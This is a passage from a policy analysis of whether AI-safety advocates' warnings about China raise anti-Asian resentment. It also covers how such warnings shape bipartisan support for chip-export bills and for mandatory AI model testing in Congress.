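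Timing may also have mattered, because most Americans already knew by May 2020 where the virus had come from and may have learned nothing new from Kim's text. Dolan (2025), in *COVID-19 coverage linked to rise in anti-Asian sentiment, especially among Trump supporters*, describes a study in which favorable attitudes toward Asians declined as news coverage of the pandemic intensified, especially coverage that linked the virus to China. Attitudes could have worsened before Kim's study began. But Ralston still found an effect in 2021, when Americans had also heard a great deal about China's rise, so familiarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

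The choice of measure could also have affected the results. Three of the six statements in Kim's resentment scale describe Asian Americans as too competitive or too ambitious. A text about losing ground to China might make people agree with those statements more readily than a text about a virus. Questions about particular people may also detect smaller changes in attitude than questions about a group. In *Pandemic and prejudice*, another survey experiment, a reminder of COVID-19 worsened attitudes toward hypothetical East Asian coworkers, but it had a similar effect on attitudes toward Hispanic coworkers, so the cause may have been general anxiety rather than anything to do with China.

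The same study found more hostility to the idea of an East Asian supervisor in the counties that the trade war with China had hurt most. This is another hint that economic rivalry has its own effect on hostility, although those counties may differ from others in many ways.

Some of the disagreement could be chance. If Ralston's 4% means four points on a 100-point scale, and scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, his effect would be 0.2 standard deviations, which Kim would probably have detected. But if Ralston's four groups had about 300 people each, an effect had to be at least 0.16 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Studies that can detect only fairly large effects tend to overstate the ones they find, so the true effect of Ralston's message may well be smaller than he reported.

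### From attitudes to treatment

Messages about China could also do harm without changing anyone's attitudes. Kim suggests that political rhetoric may embolden people who already resent Asian Americans to say so or act on it, which resembles the "license" that People's Action describes. Harassment could then increase while average survey answers stayed the same, and none of these experiments would detect the increase.

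Government programs can affect people more directly than messages do. People's Action says harassment of Muslims was widespread after the attacks of September 11, 2001, even though George W. Bush called Islam "a religion of peace." It blames policies that treated Muslims as threats. By the same reasoning, careful wording in a speech about China would not make up for a law that singled out Chinese Americans.

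The China Initiative, a Justice Department program against Chinese economic espionage, is a recent example. It began in 2018 and led to investigations of many scientists of Chinese descent, often on little evidence. The Biden administration ended it in 2022. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) reports a survey of American scientists of Chinese origin, taken during the program's last months, in which 61% said they had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them. The sample was not random, and according to the study its biases probably exaggerate the harm, but two similar surveys gave consistent results.

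The historian Madeline Hsu calls the use of race or national origin to identify possible spies "a crude instrument" that does not improve national security, according to Bick (2026). Safety advocates' proposals to protect AI models from theft could encourage such profiling, depending on how companies comply. A rule requiring companies to secure the computers that hold model weights would carry little risk of discrimination, but a vague duty to keep out Chinese spies could lead them to distrust employees with Chinese names, even if lawmakers didn't intend that.

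Asian American groups still expect accusations against China to cause harm. *Asian-American groups fear Trump’s escalating rhetoric will fuel racism in US* (Magnier, July 2026) reports that community leaders feared more hate crimes after Trump accused China of interfering in elections. But rivalry with China is only one source of hostility. *License to Hate* (Stop AAPI Hate, 2026) finds anti-immigrant sentiment in a growing number of anti-Asian incidents between January 2023 and June 2026, which it links to rhetoric and policies aimed at immigrants. Advocates who talk about China could add to hostility toward Asian Americans, but they are not its main cause.

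### A larger effect on the intended audience

If the Stanford result is right, the China argument increases resentment most among Republicans, the people it is meant to win over. Using the argument only in conservative media might protect progressive support, but it would direct the message at the audience whose attitudes toward Asian Americans it worsens most. The stories that made people more resentful also made them more hawkish, so an advocate may not be able to increase hawkishness without some of the resentment.

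He and Xie found that the higher Trump's share of a county's vote in 2016, the less its residents trusted the man in the photograph, and that the decline was steepest when he was an Asian American. Residents of strongly Republican counties trusted the man about equally whether he lived in New York or Beijing, while residents of strongly Democratic counties trusted him more if he lived in New York. Republicans may therefore be more likely than Democrats to associate a threat from China with Asian Americans. However, the study compared counties, and many people in a Republican county are not Republicans.

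Kim, by contrast, found that Republicans reacted no differently, though his message had no effect on anyone. In Yeung and Xu's experiment, warnings about China made Democrats more willing to restrict scientific exchange with it, a policy that would affect many Chinese scientists. Republicans still support such restrictions more than Democrats do. *Americans favor cooperation with China, despite Washington's tougher approach* (Collitt, Jao and Tsai, 2026) reports that 34% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats would ban Chinese students and researchers from coming to the United States to do research.

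The harm an advocate could do also depends on how many people hear the message. Mentioning Chinese theft in a private meeting with a senator's staff adds almost nothing to what the public hears about China. An advertising campaign would add more, and so would speeches by a senator who took up the argument. If the China argument is needed mainly to persuade Republicans in Congress, as the voter surveys suggest, advocates can use it there with less risk than in public, though they would have less control over what the legislators said afterward.

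### Saying "Chinese Communist Party" instead of "China"

A common recommendation is to name the people responsible. *AAJC Messaging Guidance* (2023), from the Asian American civil rights organization Advancing Justice-AAJC, advises speakers to criticize the Chinese Communist Party's harmful policies rather than "China" or "the Chinese", and to mention specific actions. Some advocates of AI safeguards already name the party, including Chhabra in his testimony for Anthropic and Steinhauser in his appeal to conservatives.

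None of the experiments described here tested whether that phrase helps. The closest evidence comes from a June 2025 survey of more than 2,000 adults by the Committee of 100, an organization of prominent Chinese Americans. Participants were randomly assigned to read an invented news article that blamed intellectual property theft on either "China" or the "Chinese government".

Collitt and colleagues report that 28% of people who read about the "Chinese government" viewed Chinese immigrants very favorably, compared with 14% of those who read about "China". Those who read about the "Chinese government" were also more likely to consider people of Chinese descent in the United States much more loyal to America than to China (21% versus 11%). Collitt had predicted this, reasoning that "China" may implicate the Chinese people in what their government does.

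Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are surprising for such a small change of wording, and they come from only one experiment. The published figures are not broken down by party, and they cover only the most favorable answers, so they do not show whether the wording also reduced hostility. Everyone in the experiment read an article that blamed a theft on China or its government. Without a group that read no such article, the experiment can't show whether the more careful version was harmless or only less harmful.

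It is also unclear whether "Chinese Communist Party" would work as well as "Chinese government". A suspicious person can imagine that a Chinese American colleague is a party member. People's Action lists "you are CCP" among the sentiments in reports of anti-Asian incidents. Advancing Justice-AAJC itself warns that careless use of the party's name can implicate people who pose no threat.

On current evidence, advocates have better reason to say "the Chinese government" than "the Chinese Communist Party". Republicans might find the first phrase less stirring, but nobody has compared the two. The wording deserves some care because many Americans already doubt Asian Americans' loyalty. In 2025, 40% of Americans thought Asian Americans were more loyal to their countries of origin than to the United States, about twice the share in 2021, according to *Survey finds ‘perpetual foreigner’ stereotype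 persists for Asian Americans* (General, 2026).

### The lack of evidence on AI messages

None of these experiments used a message about AI. GovAI's 2019 experiment described an AI arms race with China, but its results concerned military investment and cooperation, not attitudes toward Asian Americans. The one incident involving AI comes from China Daily's *Geopolitical tensions fuel bias concerns* (2026), which says two Republican delegates in Maryland targeted Chao Wu, a Chinese American delegate, over an AI bill he had proposed. China Daily is a Chinese state newspaper and has an interest in publishing such stories, and a single dispute between politicians is weak evidence of the effect of safety messages.

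The existing experiments give some idea of which AI messages are riskier. A warning that Chinese agents will steal American models closely resembles the espionage story that lowered ratings of Chinese American job applicants. A warning that advanced chips would strengthen the Chinese military is closer to Ralston's text about China's military rise. Engagious's script, which calls for export controls without using China to explain why AI is dangerous, resembles both texts less.

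Researchers could find out more at little extra cost by adding the six questions on resentment to the end of an experiment on whether the China argument persuades Republicans to support testing. But they would need about 1,570 Republicans in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. With 500 in each group, they would miss an effect of that size about two times in three.

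## What the argument does to alliances between populist Republicans and progressives

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the November 2026 midterms and take control in January 2027. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and utility bills that they blamed on data centers. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI probably did not decide many races, but strong AI legislation is now much more likely. Supporters of such legislation will still need some Republicans, and what the supporters say about China could affect which Republicans join them.

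### Restraining technology firms or leading in AI

In the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, Daniel Castro describes two alliances that could form. One would join progressive Democrats and populist Republicans, who both want to curb the largest technology companies and slow AI down. His example is the cooperation between Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser. This alliance could push for pauses in AI development, moratoriums on data centers, rules on model safety, and heavy taxes on AI companies. The other would join moderates of both parties who want the United States to lead in AI and ordinary Americans to benefit from it. They might fund safety research, support the government's center for AI standards, and speed up the use of AI in health care and education.

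The Center prefers the second alliance, calling the moderates "pragmatic" and warning that the populists' agenda would hold back American companies. The Center is affiliated with ITIF, the think tank that attacked Blue Rose's polling. Safety advocates who want mandatory testing or a slowdown have more in common with the populist alliance, while those who would settle for voluntary testing and research money could work with the moderates.

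Legislators don't divide neatly into the Center's two alliances. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) describes them as "all over the map", even within their own parties. The alliances also leave no obvious place for the security hawks of both parties, who won some AI votes by very wide margins in 2026.

### Chip bills with support from both parties

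On January 12, 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by New York Republican Michael Lawler. CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department does not count cloud computing as an export, so a Chinese company that can't buy an advanced chip may still be able to rent one in another country. The bill would let the department regulate such rentals. All 22 opponents were Republicans, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026).

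Nine days later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Brian Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 to 2. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the bill would require licenses for some chips, prohibit sales of more powerful ones to "countries of concern", and let Congress block a license. Republicans Andy Barr and Rich McCormick voted against it. A third Republican, Darrell Issa, voted "present" after saying the bill would make Congress a regulator and that "Congress is not a good regulator".

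In March the same committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The original sponsors listed in FDD Action (2026) are evenly divided by party and include Ted Lieu, the Democrat who also wrote the AI Kill Switch Act. The table compares the chip bills with the main testing bill.

| Bill | Sponsors | Vote or status | Who would face new rules |
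|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Lawler (R) | House, 369–22; all 22 opponents Republican | Companies that rent out controlled chips |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Mast (R) and 15 Republican cosponsors | House committee, 42–2, with one "present"; all three Republican | Chip exporters |
| Chip Security Act | Four Republicans and four Democrats | House committee, 42–0 | Chip exporters |
| MATCH Act | Ricketts and Risch (R); Schumer and Kim (D) | Part of the Senate's defense bill | Foreign makers of chipmaking equipment |
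| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | Sponsors still asking for a vote in September 2026 | American AI developers |

Every Democrat who voted in committee supported Mast's bill, although all its cosponsors were Republicans and Mast argued for it in very hawkish language. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), he says it would keep chips from "Chinese commie spies". If such language drove Democratic legislators away from chip controls, some should have voted against the bill. But they were voting on the bill's text rather than Mast's language, many already favored it, and members of a foreign affairs committee may be more hawkish than their colleagues. The vote also doesn't show how activists outside Congress respond to such language.

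Before the vote, the advocacy group ARI made the China argument privately, giving committee Republicans a fact sheet noting that China admits it can't beat the United States in AI without better chips, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). ARI also used the sheet to tell them the bill would support Trump's AI Action Plan by speeding up exports to allies. Nobody knows whether the sheet changed any votes.

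The Chip Security Act is relevant to testing because it would put new duties on American companies. Legis1 suggests that the bill's language about adversaries helps explain why Republicans "who might otherwise be wary" of new mandates have signed on. The China argument can apparently persuade Republicans to accept binding rules for American firms. So far, though, they have accepted rules about where a chip goes, and a rule about whether a model is safe enough to release would go considerably further.

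### Republican divisions over chip sales

The Trump administration has changed its mind about chip sales several times. It halted exports of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). That December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to China, with 25% going to the US government. The White House was thus citing the race with China to oppose a slowdown while allowing sales that many Republicans thought would help China catch up.

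Security hawks objected to those sales. When David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, endorsed a post saying that Mast's bill would handicap the president, Mast replied that Sacks could advise Trump to sell H200s to China, but "I advise the opposite". In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Scissors and Wong (2026) argue that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China can exploit. Other conservatives side with the chip industry. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) argues for keeping the chip controls out of the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA).

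Republican hawks have mostly avoided attacking Trump himself. Mast presented his bill as support for limits that Trump had already imposed. When the Rhode Island Democrat Gabe Amo proposed adding a statement that selling H200s to China endangers national security, the committee rejected it along party lines. Republicans willing to restrict chip sales would not vote to call the president's sales dangerous. A Democrat who uses the China argument to attack Trump may therefore lose the Republicans the argument is supposed to attract.

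They have been less restrained about Nvidia. In November three Republican committee chairmen asked its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about his dealings with an executive of another company. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026) describes her as "a publicly reported Chinese intelligence asset". Huang told legislators he did not believe she was a spy, and some of them accused him of "willful blindness" to security risks, according to Scripps News' *Lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO of 'willful blindness' to national security risks* (2026). Nobody has shown publicly that the allegation about her is true. The affair has drawn more attention to chip controls, but through a story about hidden agents. In experiments, stories of that kind lowered people's ratings of Chinese American job applicants.

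### Populist voters and the Institute for Family Studies survey

Populist Republicans such as Josh Hawley distrust technology firms for reasons that have little to do with China. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, a study for the conservative-leaning Institute for Family Studies, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with larger samples in five Republican states and Michigan. They showed voters statements about AI without naming the speakers. Forty-four percent agreed with Hawley's statement that AI is "against the working man". Thirty-five percent agreed with Sacks's statement that the United States must do everything it can to help its companies win, including cutting red tape, and 21% disagreed.

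Sacks's statement is close to the China argument for speed, though the quoted passage doesn't name a country. His statement was less popular than Hawley's, but more people agreed with it than disagreed, so the results don't show that voters reject talk of winning. Toscano and Stone don't break these results down by party.

They also ran an experiment in which each respondent considered a Democratic or a Republican candidate who held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centers. Respondents then said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

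Trump voters and Harris voters both favored candidates who would hold companies liable. Nationally, Republican voters were roughly neutral toward Republican candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws. They opposed such candidates in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024 and favored them in the states where he did worst.

People don't always predict their own votes well, and Toscano and Stone advise taking the answers "with a grain of salt". The Institute for Family Studies has also campaigned against overriding state laws, so it had an interest in the result. None of the three positions concerned China or the testing of advanced models.

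Still, the survey suggests that a Republican senator from a strongly Republican state could support rules for AI companies without citing China. Protecting children might be as good a reason. The survey also suggests that the speed argument is weakest among the voters most opposed to Republicans who would override state laws, a group that includes many of Trump's strongest supporters. In December 2025, Trump warned that the American lead in AI "won't last long" if 50 states could make their own rules, according to a report in The Hill reposted by Spiegelstuff (2025). Nobody has tested whether hearing this warning would change these voters' minds.

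### The remote-access rule and the defense bill

In November 2026 the administration restricted remote access to AI chips without waiting for Congress. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on November 19 and requires licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The license requirement applies to the chips rather than to their rental, presumably because Lawler's bill, which would give the Commerce Department power over rentals, is not yet law.

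The rule could slow Chinese developers considerably. The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the estimate is right, that delay would be far longer than a 30-day government test of an American model. But the administration could withdraw the rule as easily as it has changed its other chip policies.

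A law would be harder to reverse. In July 2026, senators added the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to their version of the defense bill. As of December 4, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three in the final bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last legislator whose approval they needed, and that he gave it on December 3. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as saying it was the first time he had signaled his support.

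The agreed measures would stop sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. Exporters would have to track chips sent abroad, and allied countries would have 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment. Negotiators softened the provision on servicing equipment already in China, so companies such as the Dutch firm ASML would need permission rather than face a ban.

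None of this was law on December 4. Leaders had not released the final text, both houses still had to pass it, and Trump had to sign it. The previous year's defense bill is a reason for caution. The Senate's version contained Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips. The White House reportedly opposed the measure after Nvidia protested, and the law Trump signed did not include it, according to The Star's *Trump signs defence bill restricting investment in Chinese tech, military firms* (2025). The same law left out a widely rumored moratorium on state AI laws, as StateScoop (2025) reported, so advocates of both versions of the China argument failed to get their main demand in that bill.

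Banks has since begun presenting his proposals as Trump's. According to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), he said his new bill would "reinforce President Trump's policy and ensure continued American AI dominance". In July, he said it would also have the Commerce Department write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" for beating China. A bill to restrict chips would then also commit the government to a plan for winning the race, which is what progressive critics of the China argument warn about.

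### How each version affects the two alliances

The China argument for speed directly threatens an alliance of progressives and populist Republicans, because almost everything on their agenda would slow American companies down. The Republicans would probably leave first, because MAGA supporters are more hawkish on China and less likely to want more regulation than other Republicans. Progressives have less reason to leave, since most already distrust the argument.

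The China argument for restriction can help this alliance when its target is a company that profits from selling to China. In September 2026 Senate Democrats pressed for votes on chip controls while Xi Jinping was visiting Washington. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) quotes Elizabeth Warren, a leading progressive, as saying that "tech billionaires like Nvidia's Jensen Huang" should not decide AI policy for their own profit. Banks made a similar complaint in December, when he told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill. A progressive and a populist can agree with these complaints without agreeing about China's intentions.

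Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said at Warren's news conference that Trump was handing China the technology "to win the AI race". Wanting to win a race is also a reason not to slow American developers down, so Warren's version of the argument leaves more room for the rules that this alliance wants.

The alliance would have the most trouble agreeing on China if it proposed an AI pause. Sanders has called for working with Chinese scientists on AI regulation, while Bannon has spent years campaigning against the Chinese Communist Party. They could agree to deny China chips and still disagree about whether to negotiate with it. The chip bills may also make negotiation harder. The Chinese government says such measures would "severely undermine" international trade. In *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, Chow (2026) calls their addition to the defense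 bill a new escalation of the rivalry.

Moderates of both parties have less trouble with the China argument, since they already want American leadership. The version that calls for faster AI development suits them well, and so does the version that calls for chip restrictions, except where moderates are close to the companies that have lobbied against the chip bills. A safety advocate could cite Chinese theft or sabotage to persuade them to support testing, though they might support only chip controls, as most Republicans who use the argument have done.

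Talk of beating China is riskiest for advocates who want binding rules on American developers, because it appeals to moderates, who want those rules less, and could divide progressives and populists, who both want them more. Advocates can avoid this problem by not mentioning China, as ARI, the Institute for Family Studies, Public Citizen and others did in their letter to Senate leaders.

### Democratic control and Trump's signature

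While Republicans ran Congress, a single chairman could stop a bill, so Scott's approval mattered a great deal. From January 2027 Democrats will hold the chairmanships, and Warren, the senior Democrat on Scott's committee, is in line to replace him. Advocates will no longer need an argument that persuades a Republican chairman to schedule a vote. They will need progressives like Warren more than before, so offending them will do more harm.

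Advocates will still need Republican votes on the Senate floor. If Democrats held 54 seats and all voted in favor, a bill would need six Republicans to reach 60 votes, and 13 to reach the 67 required to override a veto. In the House, an override with every member voting would take 290 votes, so if Democrats held 240 seats, they would need 50 Republicans.

Six senators are few enough for advocates to choose an argument for each. In private meetings, they could talk to Hawley about workers and technology companies, and to a hawk like Banks about theft and sabotage, with less risk of increasing public hostility toward Asian Americans. A national campaign using the China argument would target these senators much less precisely. It would also do less to persuade younger Republicans, who are less hostile to China than older ones.

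An override needs far broader Republican support, and the China argument has a better record of winning it, at least on chips. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act with 94% of the votes cast, well above the two thirds an override requires. No testing bill has had a comparable vote. Even the chip votes may overstate how many Republicans would oppose Trump, because voting for a bill is easier for them than voting to override the president. The committee's Republicans would not support even Amo's mild criticism of Trump's chip sales.

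Trump is also the conservative whose agreement matters most, and the China argument has not persuaded him to bind American companies. His objection is already based on the premise that China is dangerous, so telling him this does not answer it. Advocates would come closer to answering it by showing him that testing is quick or that it protects American models from theft.

Mandatory testing would be harder to veto if Democrats added it to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, and Democrats will control the committees that write the next one. Trump would have to reject the whole bill to stop the tests. He did veto a defense bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him. A China argument for testing would fit among the bill's other defense measures. Progressives would have a harder choice, because voting for the tests would also mean voting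 for the military budget. The 2025 bill authorized about $900 billion.
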